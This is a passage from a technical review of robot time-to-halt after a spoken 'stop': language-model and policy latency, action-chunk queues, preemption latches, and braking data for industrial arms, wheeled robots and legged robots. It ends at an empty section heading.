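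Large cloud models add much longer delays. For the Gemini figure in the first table, Baumann and colleagues timed 475 queries during 100 searches. The average was higher than the median, which suggests that some queries took much longer than most. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for such delays, the published average and median imply that about one query in 20 took more than 22 s.

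The network can account for little of this delay, since even the slowest connection in Jiang and colleagues' calculations adds only about 0.27 s. Most of the time must be spent generating the model's reasoning and answer and waiting for servers shared with many other customers. The study timed only complete replies, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A faster connection would barely shorten the slow replies, which matter more than the median for a robot that has to stop.

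### A Gemini-controlled arm from microphone to movement

In *Embedded Voice-Controlled AI Assistant for Robotic Arm Operation in Industrial Automation*, Abd Manap, Teow and Putra (2025) timed the complete chain from speech to motor signals. A Raspberry Pi sends recorded speech to Google's cloud speech recogniser. The Pi then sends the text to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and relatively fast Google model, and turns the reply into signals for the arm's six motors. Each command therefore requires two round trips over the internet, one after the other.

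The researchers gave ten commands three times each and measured the time from audio input to arm movement. Simple movements such as "Move the arm to left" took 3.4 to 3.7 s on average. The slowest command, "Tell me about ducks and reset the arm", took 10.07 s. These times include speech recognition, so they cover t_hear as well as t_interpret. The system has timing checkpoints after each stage, but the paper reports only totals, so Gemini's share of the delay is unknown.

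"Don't move" was the fastest, at 2.28 s. The correct response was for the arm to stay where it was, so this was not a stopping time. It is also unclear what the 2.28 s measured, because no movement marked the end of the trial.

The most urgent command, "A fire is happening in front of you, move away", took 8.38 s on average, and the arm responded correctly in only one of three scored attempts. The researchers repeated failed attempts until the arm responded correctly, so the average covers only successful responses and excludes the delay from retrying.

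Two engineering students then used the system without training. The command "Move to the opposite of left", which had averaged 3.71 s in the researchers' own trials, took them 5.65 and 7.44 s. Two people are too few to establish a typical delay, but developers' own trials may well understate how long such a system takes for other users.

### VITA-E's standby model

VITA-E, Liu and colleagues' humanoid system with an active and a standby copy of one model, keeps one copy free and also uses a special first token. Both copies run on a server that exchanges sensor data and commands with the robot.

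The standby copy processes "stop" with the highest priority and begins its answer with the halt token. The resulting halt command still has to override any movements already in the robot's queue.

To teach the model when to produce the halt token, Liu and colleagues took recordings of robots carrying out tasks and inserted a new user input, such as "Stop!", at a random point. The correct answer for each training example was the halt token followed by a short spoken confirmation. The random placement exposes the model to the command at every stage of a task.

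Human evaluators judged 0% of the model's responses to an emergency stop correct before this training and 100% after it. The original model often failed at physical commands in general, describing a plan or replying that it could not interact with the physical world. A capable general-purpose model may therefore understand the word "stop" and still not produce output that halts a robot.

In a separate test on a Fourier GR2 humanoid, the system carried out all 30 emergency stops, though 30 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent. It also interrupted its own speech in all 30 trials, but switched to a new task in only 28. The researchers attribute the failures to the model treating the new order as conversation, so the robot answered but continued what it was doing. If the model made the same mistake with "stop", the robot would reply and keep moving.

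The only delay that Liu and colleagues report is an average of 2.26 s for spoken replies over ten tests. They do not report the time-to-halt, which could be shorter or longer. The halt token comes first, whereas a spoken reply also needs words and synthesised speech, so the decision to stop may come sooner than 2.26 s. But the reply time does not include sending the halt command to the robot or braking.

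Xiao and Cossovich report that their wheelchair arm halted in all 20 trials, with a median time of 210 ms from the end of the word to the last joint motion. Adding 0.4 s for the word gives a time-to-halt of about 0.6 s. Even with the word included, this is less than half the 1.32 s that Ding and colleagues' four-legged robot needed after the word had ended, although a small, light arm is also easier to stop. Xiao and Cossovich's stop route bypasses the language model, so their figure contains no t_interpret of the kind VITA-E has.

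### When a new instruction reaches the policy

A robot can also lose time because its software checks for new instructions only at certain moments. The slowest arrangement is to check only when the current step ends. Liu and colleagues say that Hi Robot, an earlier system from the company Physical Intelligence, works this way, but Hi Robot's own paper describes a faster arrangement.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two models. A high-level model takes the camera images and the user's request and outputs a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread". A VLA policy turns that command into movements. The high-level model runs again after one second or as soon as the user says something new, whichever comes first.

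The steps in the system's training data generally last one to three seconds, so a new instruction that had to wait for the end of a step would wait 0.5 to 1.5 s on average, and as much as 3 s if it came at the start of a long one. Checking for new instructions once a second would reduce the average to 0.5 s. Running the model as soon as an instruction arrives removes this wait, although the user's words still have to pass through a speech recogniser, the high-level model and the VLA policy.

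Shi and colleagues do not report delays for these stages. They tested interruptions such as "that's not trash" and "leave it alone", which concern what the robot should do with an object. These tests do not show how quickly the arm would stop if someone's hand were in the way.

*SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes the high-level model and lets a single policy accept a new instruction at any time step. The policy runs at 15 Hz on a desktop graphics card, so the next step begins at most 67 ms after a new instruction arrives, and 33 ms after on average. Liu and colleagues object that processing language at every step limits how large the model can be. A larger model may understand unusual phrasing better, but "stop" is a simple command, so the smaller model's speed probably matters more here.

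However, SwitchVLA has no behaviour for stopping. Its policy chooses between continuing the task, reversing recent movements and moving towards the start of a new task. If the gripper is touching an object when the instruction changes, the policy has learned to reverse. Reversing is sensible when a customer wants a different item, but could be dangerous if someone has stepped behind the arm. The tests count an unexpected halt as a failure.

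The experiments also show that a policy can receive a new instruction quickly and still not follow it. On two pairs of real robot arms, Li and colleagues changed the task while the gripper was in contact with an object. SwitchVLA completed the change in 95.1% and 96.5% of trials. π0, a widely used VLA policy without special training for such changes, never succeeded during contact, but it succeeded in 50.1% and 75.0% of trials when the change came before the gripper touched anything. In the failures during contact, the robot often dropped the object or ignored the new instruction.

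These were changes of task, not commands to stop, but a developer who simply replaces a policy's instruction with "stop" relies on the same ability to follow a new instruction. If the policy ignores the new instruction, there is no decision to stop, and t_interpret never ends.

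## Movements already queued when the command arrives

When the software decides to stop, the robot may still have about a second of planned movement waiting to run. This delay is t_queue, the third term of the time-to-halt sum. It can be a few hundredths of a second if a program cancels the planned movements, or a full second if the robot can't stop until the policy plans new ones.

### Why policies output chunks

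The robots in this section need a new command every 20 to 50 ms, and a large policy cannot compute one that quickly. π0, for example, takes 46 ms on a desktop graphics card just to process its input, while its robot needs a command every 20 ms (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*). If π0 computed one movement at a time, the robot would have to wait after each one.

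An action chunk reduces the computation needed per movement, because one computation produces many movements. It also keeps those movements consistent. Two separate computations may produce different paths around an obstacle, one above it and one below, and a robot that switched between them halfway would jerk.

Five quantities describe how a robot uses its chunks. The right-hand column gives their values for the two-armed robots that Black and colleagues tested.

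| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δt | Control step, the time between two commands | 20 ms |
| H | Prediction length, the number of actions in a chunk | 50 |
| s | Execution horizon, the number of actions the robot carries out before it uses a new chunk | 25 |
| δ | Inference delay in seconds | 0.11–0.14 s |
| d | Inference delay in whole control steps, δ/Δt rounded down | About 6 |

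H is larger than s because the spare actions keep the robot moving while the policy computes the next chunk.

### How long a new instruction waits

The policy reads its instruction and camera images at the start of each computation. If "stop" reaches the robot only as a new instruction to the policy, a "stop" that arrives during one computation has to wait for the next.

In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps moving while the policy computes. A new computation starts every s steps, and its result arrives d steps later. If "stop" arrives just before a computation starts, it waits only d steps. If it arrives just after, it waits s steps for the next start and then d steps for the result. On average it waits half of s and all of d:

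worst wait = (s + d)·Δt

average wait = (s/2 + d)·Δt

With Δt = 20 ms, s = 25 and d = 5, the wait is 0.60 s at worst, 0.35 s on average and 0.10 s at best. In the worst case, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 30 cm before it began to brake. A single trial could give any value in this range, so a fair test has to vary when the stop command arrives within a chunk.

*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) gives the same limits for camera images. The image the robot acts on is always at least d steps old and at most d + s steps old. Both formulas already include one run of the policy, so including that run in t_interpret would count it twice.

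In synchronous execution, the robot carries out s actions, pauses for δ while the policy computes, and then moves again. The worst moment for "stop" is just after a computation has started. The robot stands still for δ and then plays a whole chunk under the old instruction:

worst wait = δ + s·Δt

The average wait is half the worst wait, because "stop" is equally likely to arrive at any point in the cycle and the old movements end when the cycle does. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) describes a robot that receives 20 commands per second and pauses for three steps after every eight, because its policy needs about 150 ms to compute the next actions. Its worst wait is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 s, and its average is about 0.28 s. A chunk of 16 actions at the same rate would take 0.8 s, raising the worst wait to 0.95 s.

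For the same s and δ, the two arrangements have nearly the same longest wait. But the synchronous robot stands still for part of that time, so it travels less far, and its average wait is shorter by δ/2. Keeping the robot in motion therefore speeds up the task but makes stopping somewhat slower on average.

### Whether the next chunk keeps the robot still

The formulas assume that the first chunk computed with "stop" as its instruction will hold the robot still. Experiments with current policies give little reason to rely on this assumption.

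*DeRail* (2026), a study of instructions that change partway through a task, includes a test similar to a spoken "stop". The researchers fine-tuned a policy on the instruction "remain still", then switched to it while the robot was working. The policy often failed to stop. If the gripper was already close to an object, it tended to keep moving towards it.

The likely reason is the training data. In recorded demonstrations, a gripper close to an object almost always goes on to grasp it, so the model can predict the next movement from the camera image alone. In π0.5, the successor to π0, different instructions were clearly distinguishable in the part that processes language, but much less so in the part that generates movements.

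A late command is especially likely to fail. When the researchers switched π0.5 from one simulated task to another, it completed the new task in 90.0% of trials if the switch came after 10 steps, but in only 34.4% if it came after 25. The software discarded the leftover actions at the switch, so a full queue cannot explain the failures. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline when an object moved, rather than the task changing. One policy shifted its planned grasp by 89% of the object's displacement on average at the start of a task, but by only 6% after 48 actions.

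*DeRail* also proposes a remedy that raised π0.5's success on a harder set of switches from 5.8% to 54.6%. A program finds other tasks whose recorded movements pass close to the gripper's current position. It has the policy compute movements for those tasks and for the new instruction, then pushes the robot further in the direction in which the new instruction's movements differ from the others. This suits a change of target, but it could make the robot reverse after a "stop". If the policy already outputs zero movement for "stop" and forward movement for a nearby task, the difference points backwards.

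Removing the instruction does not work either. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained policies an empty instruction, and the robot started moving in every episode. They tested three remedies, including adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" and fine-tuning a policy to hold still when it received no real task. The fine-tuned policy never completed a task in such cases, but it did not reliably keep the robot still.

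More targeted training gives better results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, first showed that a test from the starting position can be misleading. Some policies trained not to turn on a stove left it off when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over from another policy halfway through the task.

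The researchers then replaced the recorded movements at every stage of the forbidden task's demonstrations with a command to stay put. After this training, which they call SAFI, the policy completed forbidden tasks after a takeover in 1.3% of simulated episodes, compared with 99.7% for the original policy. They recorded no dropped objects. With a method adapted from language models, the policy had still completed 31.9% of tasks, with drops or similar incidents in 19.9% of episodes.

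SAFI teaches a policy to hold still during one particular task rather than to respond to the word "stop" during any task, but it suggests that a policy can learn to stop midway if its training includes doing so. Without such training, a stop command can take up to (s + d)·Δt to reach the robot's movements, and the robot may keep going after that.

### Real-time chunking

A new chunk rarely continues exactly where the old one leaves off. Real-time chunking, which Black and colleagues developed at Physical Intelligence, makes the two fit together. On their robots it works as follows:

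1. The controller takes one action from the current chunk every 20 ms.
2. Once the robot has carried out at least 25 actions since the last computation began, a background program starts a new one from the latest camera images.
3. The program estimates how many steps the computation will take, using the longest of its last ten delays.
4. The policy generates 50 new actions. The program holds the first d of them to the values in the old chunk, pulls the next ones towards the old chunk with a strength that fades to zero, and leaves the last 25 free.
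5. As soon as the new chunk is ready, the program swaps it in and skips the actions whose time has already passed.

With d = 6, the new chunk has 6 fixed actions, 19 that the program pulls towards the old plan, and 25 free ones. A new instruction cannot change the fixed actions, because the robot carries them out before the new chunk exists. They add no extra delay, since d already accounts for them in the formulas.

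The 19 pulled actions, which span 0.38 s, could lengthen the wait because the program steers them towards movements planned under the old instruction. The pull weakens quickly. Its weight, from Black and colleagues' formula, is about 0.88 for the first of these actions and 0.19 for the tenth. If the pull still kept the robot moving until the last one, the worst wait would grow from (s + d)·Δt, or 0.62 s, to H·Δt, or 1.0 s. The real effect is probably much smaller, but the experiments measured how well and how fast robots completed fixed tasks, not how they responded to a new instruction.

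*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of real-time chunking, in which the policy learns during training to continue from actions the robot has already committed to. Each training example supplies the first d actions of a recorded movement, and the policy has to produce the rest. Values of d ranged from 0 to 10, which covers delays of up to 200 ms. On the robot, only the d committed actions constrain the new chunk.

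This version also needs less computing. Its total inference delay averaged 108 ms, compared with 135 ms for the original method on the same server, so a stop comes about 27 ms sooner. But in training, the committed actions and their continuation come from the same recording. Unless some recordings contain an interrupted movement, the policy has not been trained on a fast reach followed by a sudden halt.

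Other variants change how many actions are fixed or pulled. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FreeBar, which replaces the most computationally demanding step in real-time chunking with a simple formula and cuts inference time by more than 45%. In its timing test, with H = 16, s = 6 and d = 3, FreeBar fixes three actions, pulls three and leaves ten free. The original method would pull seven and leave six free, so FreeBar leaves four more actions free to follow a new instruction.

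*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to policies that generate movements one token at a time. The number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk, so the delay does too. The system therefore always fixes the next 0.4 s of movement and guarantees that the computation finishes within that time. Even if it finishes early, a new instruction doesn't affect the robot's movement until 0.4 s after the start of the computation that uses it. If "stop" arrives just after a computation has started, the wait can approach 0.8 s.

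Some methods prepare the policy for the delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on randomly chosen delays and scores only the actions the robot would still have time to carry out. *FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) predicts what the cameras will show when the new chunk begins. This prediction helps with changes the robot itself causes, because the program already has the upcoming movements, but it cannot help with a spoken stop, which nothing in the camera images or queued actions would reveal in advance.

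### Longer chunks and slower stops

Developers have good reasons to lengthen chunks. In *When to Switch*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a small arm that picks up a bowl and places it on a plate. With a planned execution horizon of 5 actions, the arm was idle for 2.11 s per successful trial and succeeded in 36% of trials. With 20 actions, idle time fell to 0.40 s and success rose to 48%. Their method, RACE, helps the policy predict when a task moves from one part to the next, such as from reaching to grasping. It raised success to 66% with the same 20 actions.

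The table applies the two wait formulas to this arm and to the robots described above.

| Source | Commands per second | s | Inference delay | Average wait | Worst wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, robot pauses while computing | 20 | 8 | 0.15 s | 0.28 s | 0.55 s |
| Black and colleagues, real-time chunking | 50 | 25 | 0.12 s | 0.37 s | 0.62 s |
| Black and colleagues, with 0.2 s of added delay | 50 | 25 | 0.32 s | 0.57 s | 0.82 s |
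| Yu and colleagues, short chunks | 30 | 7 | 0.27 s | 0.41 s | 0.54 s |
| Yu and colleagues, long chunks | 30 | 20 | 0.29 s | 0.62 s | 0.95 s |
| Yu and colleagues, long chunks with RACE | 30 | 20 | 0.37 s | 0.71 s | 1.04 s |

In the short-chunk row, s is 7 instead of the planned 5 because the next chunk usually arrived late. The waits in that row include the resulting pause of about 0.04 s per chunk. All three delays for this arm include roughly 0.11 s for capturing camera images. If the software reads the instruction only after capturing the images, the waits are about 0.11 s shorter.

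Longer chunks made the arm better at its task but nearly doubled the longest wait. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has fewer chances to react, for instance to a person entering its workspace, and call for additional safeguards near people. A benchmark that scores only success and speed would not measure the longer wait.

Chunks can only be shortened so far, because the policy cannot start a new computation before the last one finishes. This means s cannot be smaller than d. With s = d = 6 and 20 ms steps, the robot may still wait up to 0.24 s before acting on a stop command. Reducing s further requires a faster policy.

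Adaptive methods shorten a chunk only where its later actions seem unreliable. A long, smooth reach is easy to predict, so they may leave its chunks long, even though this may be when the arm is moving fastest and a person most needs it to stop. In Yu and colleagues' comparison on a simulated benchmark, two adaptive methods averaged 8.6 and 9.5 actions per chunk and completed about 25% of tasks, while RACE, with 20 actions per chunk, completed 33%.

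Correcting a chunk while it runs is more promising. Sendai and colleagues add a small network that adjusts every action using the latest camera images. In a simulated test with s = 40 and d = 10, this raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%. One version of the network also receives the instruction at every step, so it could in principle respond to "stop" after one step instead of up to 50. But it was trained only to make the policy's actions more like the recorded ones, so cancelling a movement would need different training examples.

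Playing chunks faster makes the robot stop sooner but travel farther first, so it ends up closer to a person in its way. Chen's program follows the path in each chunk at up to several times the recorded speed. With s = 8, d = 2 and 50 ms steps, a stop at normal speed waits up to 10 control steps, or 0.50 s. At double speed, the robot finishes the eight actions in four steps, so the longest wait falls to 0.30 s. But it carries out 12 planned actions in that time instead of 10, so it travels 20% farther before it starts to brake. Its braking distance is also about four times as long.

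### Cancelling movements below the policy

Preemption avoids the wait for a new chunk. A program between the policy and the motors cancels the queued actions and brings the robot to rest, whatever the policy computes. VITA-E's halt command works similarly. If the controller checks for a stop at every 20 ms control step, t_queue is at most 20 ms plus the time the message takes to arrive. At 0.5 m/s, the gripper would travel about 1 cm before braking, instead of up to 30 cm.

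The program has to find every place where movements are waiting. The robot client usually holds the current chunk, but may already have sent part of it to the arm's controller as a trajectory, a timed path that the controller follows without further input. Emptying the client's queue doesn't stop that trajectory, so the program has to cancel it separately.

A robot may keep moving after its queue empties, depending on what each command specifies. An arm that receives target positions usually moves to the last target and stays there. A wheeled base that receives speeds may keep driving at the last speed until a timeout stops it. A robot that receives force commands may continue to accelerate. Black and colleagues, whose simulated tasks use forces, point out that such a robot has no "holding position" to fall back on.

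Freezing the last target position can also be too abrupt. If the commanded speed drops from 0.5 m/s to zero within one 20 ms step, the arm would need to decelerate at 25 m/s², about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. A real arm cannot follow such a command exactly, and it may overshoot and swing back, shake whatever it is holding, or trigger its own protective stop. When Black and colleagues averaged overlapping chunks with 0.1 s or more of added delay, the robot oscillated so violently that it triggered protective stops.

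A controlled deceleration lowers the speed over several steps. At an illustrative 5 m/s², the same arm would stop in 0.1 s, after travelling 2.5 cm. How quickly a real arm can slow down is a matter of braking, but the program has to choose the path the arm follows as it slows.

One option is to slow the arm to a halt along the path the policy had already planned. Chen's program separates the path from the speed at which the robot follows it. Chen uses this to speed robots up, but a program could also lower the speed gradually to zero. If it did this over five control steps (0.1 s), the arm would cover about two and a half steps' worth of its planned path, so the program would keep three of the queued actions and discard the rest.

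Another option is to compute a new path. When Park and colleagues' system changes its plan, it calculates a connecting movement that respects the joints' speed limits, then replaces the remaining queue. The robot continues its old actions while the system prepares the replacement. This is reasonable for catching a moving object, but for a stop it puts a planning delay back into t_queue. A simple deceleration that the controller can begin immediately is better, even if the movement is less elegant.

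A stop program needs a separate rule for the gripper. If the program sets every command to zero and zero means "open", the robot drops what it is holding. In SAFI's training examples, the arm is commanded to stay put and the gripper command is kept from the start of the chunk. A stop program can similarly keep the last gripper command. Liu and colleagues tested a scripted hold before training and used their method only for tasks where holding prevented the forbidden outcome without causing a drop or similar incident.

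### Rejecting chunks that arrive late

Emptying the queue once is not enough, because the policy may still be computing the next chunk. Suppose a computation takes 120 ms and the stop program empties the queue 40 ms after it starts. The background program in real-time chunking swaps in each new chunk as soon as it is ready, so the robot would start moving again 80 ms after the queue was emptied, still following the old instruction.

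Emptying the queue does not keep a synchronous robot stopped either, though for a different reason. Its client requests a new chunk whenever the queue runs out, so the robot pauses for the inference delay and then resumes moving.

A latch prevents both. It is a stored signal that turns on at a stop command and stays on until a person resets it. While it is on, the controller rejects every action from the policy, however recent. A latch in the policy's own program would be less reliable, because that program could crash or lose its connection while actions were still on their way to the robot.

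The order of operations matters:

1. The stop program switches on the latch.
2. It cancels the trajectory and discards all queued actions, except any that the controller needs for slowing down.
3. The controller decelerates the robot and then holds it at rest.
4. The controller rejects any chunk that arrives while the latch is on.
5. After a reset, it accepts only chunks that the policy began computing after the reset.

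The program switches on the latch before emptying the queue because a new chunk could otherwise enter between the two operations. The last rule covers chunks that the policy began computing before the reset but that arrive after it. The controller can enforce this rule with a counter that increases by one at each stop and each reset. Every chunk carries the counter's value from when its computation began, and the controller discards any chunk whose value is out of date.

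The reset should also require a new instruction. If the old one is still in place, the robot resumes the movement someone just stopped. Clearing the old instruction isn't enough, because all six policies that Jang and colleagues tested started moving when given an empty instruction.

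## Braking from the stop signal to standstill

However a stop is triggered, the robot needs time to brake. This time, t_brake, is the last term of the time-to-halt sum. Robot makers publish it for many arms, usually from tests at full speed and full load.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power that drives the motors.

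| Category | Motor power | How the robot slows | How it stays still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Mechanical brakes and friction | Brakes |
| 1 | On until standstill, then off | Motors | Brakes |
| 2 | Stays on | Motors | Motors hold the position |

The UR10e arm uses all three stop categories, according to Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021). Its emergency stop button triggers a category 1 stop, an external protective device such as a laser scanner triggers category 2, and a fault in a safety function triggers category 0.

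A program that slows the robot under motor control and then holds it still, like the one in the previous section, behaves like a category 2 stop. It could not serve as an emergency stop, because the standard, as quoted by the motor maker JVL, allows only category 0 or 1 for that purpose.

### Why cutting the power is not always best

Whether cutting the power at once gives the shortest stop depends on the brakes. Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* warns that an axis without a mechanical brake may coast for a significant distance once its motor has no power. The company's controller therefore keeps the power on for a nominal 0.5 s after an emergency stop signal so that the motors can slow the axis quickly.

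On arms with brakes, category 0 is often faster. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 1200, a small industrial arm, gives stopping data in both categories for two models. On the model that carries 7 kg and reaches 0.7 m, the three main axes stopped in 0.21 to 0.24 s in category 0 and 0.40 to 0.43 s in category 1. On the model that carries 5 kg and reaches 0.9 m, category 0 was barely faster on one axis, the third, which stopped in 0.34 s rather than 0.36 s and turned 53° in both categories.

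A faster stop can also be more dangerous. *Glossaries*, an appendix to a robot arm's manual, explains that in a category 0 stop each joint may brake as hard as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. An arm that was reaching around a person or a shelf could then swing into them. Schneider Electric's *Run-On Motions of the Robot for Risk Analysis* warns that this can cause death or serious injury. It tells users to keep a backup power supply for the control electronics so that the robot can still make a category 1 stop along its path if the mains fails.

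KUKA's *LBR iiwa 7 R800, LBR iiwa 14 R820 Specification* (2016) describes a collaborative arm, one designed to work beside people, that offers two versions of the category 1 stop. Only one version keeps the arm on its programmed path. In that version, the safety controller applies the brakes and switches off the motors within one second, even if the arm is still moving.

The UR10e's emergency stop cuts power to the tool connection as well as the joints, so a gripper that needs that power to grip could drop its load. The arm's category 2 stop does not cut power to the tool connection.

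Category 0 stops also wear the brakes, and KUKA recommends checking the stopping distance at least once a year. According to Omron's *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, too many stops on a heavy mobile robot's mechanical brakes lengthen its stopping distance, though noticeable wear generally takes hundreds of stops.

### Measured times for robot arms

The table adds two arms to the IRB 1200 and the LBR iiwa. KUKA's *KR AGILUS sixx With W and C Variants Assembly Instructions* (2013) covers the KR 6 R900, a small, fast industrial arm. ABB's *Product specification* (2021) for the IRB 760 covers a palletiser, which stacks goods and carries up to 450 kg. All the values are for the base axis, with the arm fully extended and carrying its maximum load at full speed. The last column estimates how far the arm's tip travels, calculated as the angle in radians times the arm's reach.

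| Arm | Reach | Category | Braking time | Angle | Travel at full reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA LBR iiwa 7 R800 | 0.8 m | 0 | 0.18 s | 5° | 0.07 m |
| ABB IRB 1200-7/0.7 | 0.7 m | 0 | 0.23 s | 36° | 0.44 m |
| ABB IRB 1200-7/0.7 | 0.7 m | 1 | 0.43 s | 75° | 0.92 m |
| ABB IRB 1200-5/0.9 | 0.9 m | 0 | 0.24 s | 49° | 0.77 m |
| ABB IRB 1200-5/0.9 | 0.9 m | 1 | 0.41 s | 70° | 1.10 m |
| KUKA KR 6 R900 | 0.9 m | 0 | 0.51 s | 114° | 1.78 m |
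| ABB IRB 760 | 3.2 m | 0 | 0.75 s | 33° | 1.84 m |
| ABB IRB 760 | 3.2 m | 1 | 1.19 s | 54° | 3.03 m |

Neither braking time nor arm size alone is a reliable guide to braking distance. The LBR iiwa and the smaller version of the IRB 1200 stop within 0.05 s of each other in category 0, but the end of the IRB 1200 travels about six times as far because it is moving much faster when braking begins. The KR 6 R900 is about the size of the longer version of the IRB 1200, yet it takes twice as long to stop and travels more than twice as far.

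In the tests behind these figures, KUKA and ABB moved one axis at a time, while a robot reaching for a cup moves several at once. *Robot stopping distances and times*, a chapter of an ABB manual, warns that such movements can take longer to stop. The chapter also notes that the published values include the normal hardware and software delays, so adding those delays to the time-to-halt separately would count them twice.

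The values also apply only when nothing has failed. For a single failure, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* tells users to add 0.5 s to the stopping time and to assume that each axis keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop. The extra 0.5 s would more than double the braking time of most of the small arms in the table.

ABB's *Product specification* (2020) for the IRB 14050, another small arm, notes that three of its axes may still move slightly after a stop because of gravity and inertia. Time-to-halt includes any such movement, so the test ends only when the arm is still.

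### Speed, payload, reach and gravity

A simple model of one joint shows why the figures vary so much. Suppose the joint turns at angular speed ω, the brake supplies a constant torque τ (turning force), and gravity pulls the arm onward with a torque τ_g. If the arm and its load have moment of inertia I, a measure of how hard they are to stop turning, then

t_brake = ωI/(τ − τ_g)

θ = ω²I/(2(τ − τ_g))

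where θ is the angle the joint turns while braking. Doubling the speed doubles the braking time and quadruples the angle.

Payload and reach both affect braking through the moment of inertia, I. A load of mass m at distance r from the joint adds mr² to I. A 7 kg load adds 3.4 kg·m² at 0.7 m but only 0.86 kg·m² at 0.35 m, so drawing the arm in to half its reach cuts the load's contribution by three-quarters. It also reduces how far the end of the arm travels for each degree the joint turns.

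Gravity can affect braking as much as inertia does. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, an appendix to the manual of the Elite EC66 collaborative arm, gives results for category 0 stops with a 6 kg load and joints turning at 180° per second. The base joint, which was moving the arm horizontally, took 0.21 s to stop and turned 12° in that time. The shoulder joint, which was moving the arm downward, took 0.50 s and turned 34°.

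Mounting the KR 6 R900 on a wall also changes its stopping angles, so figures for a floor-mounted robot do not apply. The base axis then lies horizontally, so gravity can turn the arm about it, and the angle it turns through during a category 0 stop grows from 114° to 163°. The second axis has less gravity to resist in some positions, and its angle falls from 127° to 68°.

The UR10e lets a user limit braking in advance by setting a maximum stopping time and distance. The controller continuously calculates how quickly the arm could stop from its present movement, and slows the arm if it is about to exceed either limit. A designer can therefore choose a value for t_brake instead of looking it up, but the robot will be slower.

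### Wheeled robots

At a given speed, a wheeled robot needs more distance to stop if its load is heavier, the load's centre of gravity is behind the drive wheels, the floor is more slippery or the robot is driving down a slope, according to *Test braking distance*, guidance from the mobile-robot maker MiR. MiR leaves the installer to test the robot's braking under the conditions of the site.

Going down a 5% slope, gravity reduces a robot's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². A warehouse robot that brakes at 2 m/s² on the flat would brake at 1.5 m/s² down this slope, and its braking distance from 2 m/s would grow from 1.0 to 1.3 m.

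How the software commands a stop can make a larger difference. The MiR250 carries up to 250 kg at up to 2.0 m/s, and MiR (2023) limits its acceleration at full load to 0.3 m/s². If a developer implemented "stop" as an ordinary command for zero speed, and the same limit applied to slowing down, the robot would take 6.7 s and travel 6.7 m before stopping from top speed. A spoken stop on such a robot should trigger the harder braking of its protective stops.

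### Robots that fall without power

A wheeled robot or a bolted-down arm can come to rest when its power is cut, but a walking robot needs its motors to hold it up. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that abruptly cutting motor power makes Spot, a four-legged robot, drop. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* therefore offers two kinds of stop. One cuts the power immediately. In the other, which the company encourages, the robot tries to stop and sit down before the power goes off.

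Sitting down as part of stopping makes it harder to decide when the halt is complete. A robot that stops walking after 0.5 s and then takes 2 s to sit has a braking time of 2.5 s, although it covers almost no ground while sitting down. A useful test would report both the time until the robot stops walking, which matters to a person in front of it, and the time until it is seated, which matters to a person with a hand under its body.

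On two legs, even stopping upright usually needs at least one more step. A common simplified model treats the robot as a weight at height h on a light leg. If the weight moves forward at speed v, the robot can come to rest above its foot only if it places the foot ahead of the weight by

x = v·√(h/g)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. With the foot any closer, the robot tips forward over it. With the foot farther away, the robot falls back. For a weight 0.9 m above the floor moving at 1 m/s, the foot has to land 0.30 m ahead. The body then loses 95% of its speed in about 0.9 s. Real robots can stop somewhat faster by using their ankles, arms and hips, but if "stop" arrives in the middle of a step, the raised foot also has to reach the ground first.

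Without power, a humanoid may fall instead of taking that step. If it is 1.7 m tall, it can hit someone 1.7 m from its feet, which is farther than it would travel in a controlled stop from walking speed. *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a page from the motor-controller vendor Synapticon, states that removing motor torque does not work as a safe stop on two legs. For ordinary stops of Fourier's GR-1 humanoid, FFTAI's *After Operation Completion* describes a separate "Stand" button that pauses the robot upright. It reserves the emergency stop for cases such as abnormal movement, an electrical fault or an imminent fall.

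A legged robot may still move with its power off. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* warns that the legs of its four-legged RBQ robot do not lock by themselves, so the robot can slide on slopes, stairs or a slippery floor.

Published stopping times for legged robots are rare. Ding and colleagues' wheeled four-legged robot typically took 0.49 s to halt after a hand gesture. This is an upper limit on its braking time, because it includes the time taken to pass on the command.

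Safety standards have not yet settled how robots that need active control to stay balanced, on legs or on wheels, should stop. IEEE (2025), an association of engineers, found that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap, and by June 2026 it had sent a committee draft to its members for comment. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. Europe is preparing to adopt the same text and began that work in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

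The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will not cover a humanoid that helps in a home or greets visitors in a shop, even though people there are less likely to know where the robot's emergency stop is and more likely to shout.

### Braking beside the earlier delays

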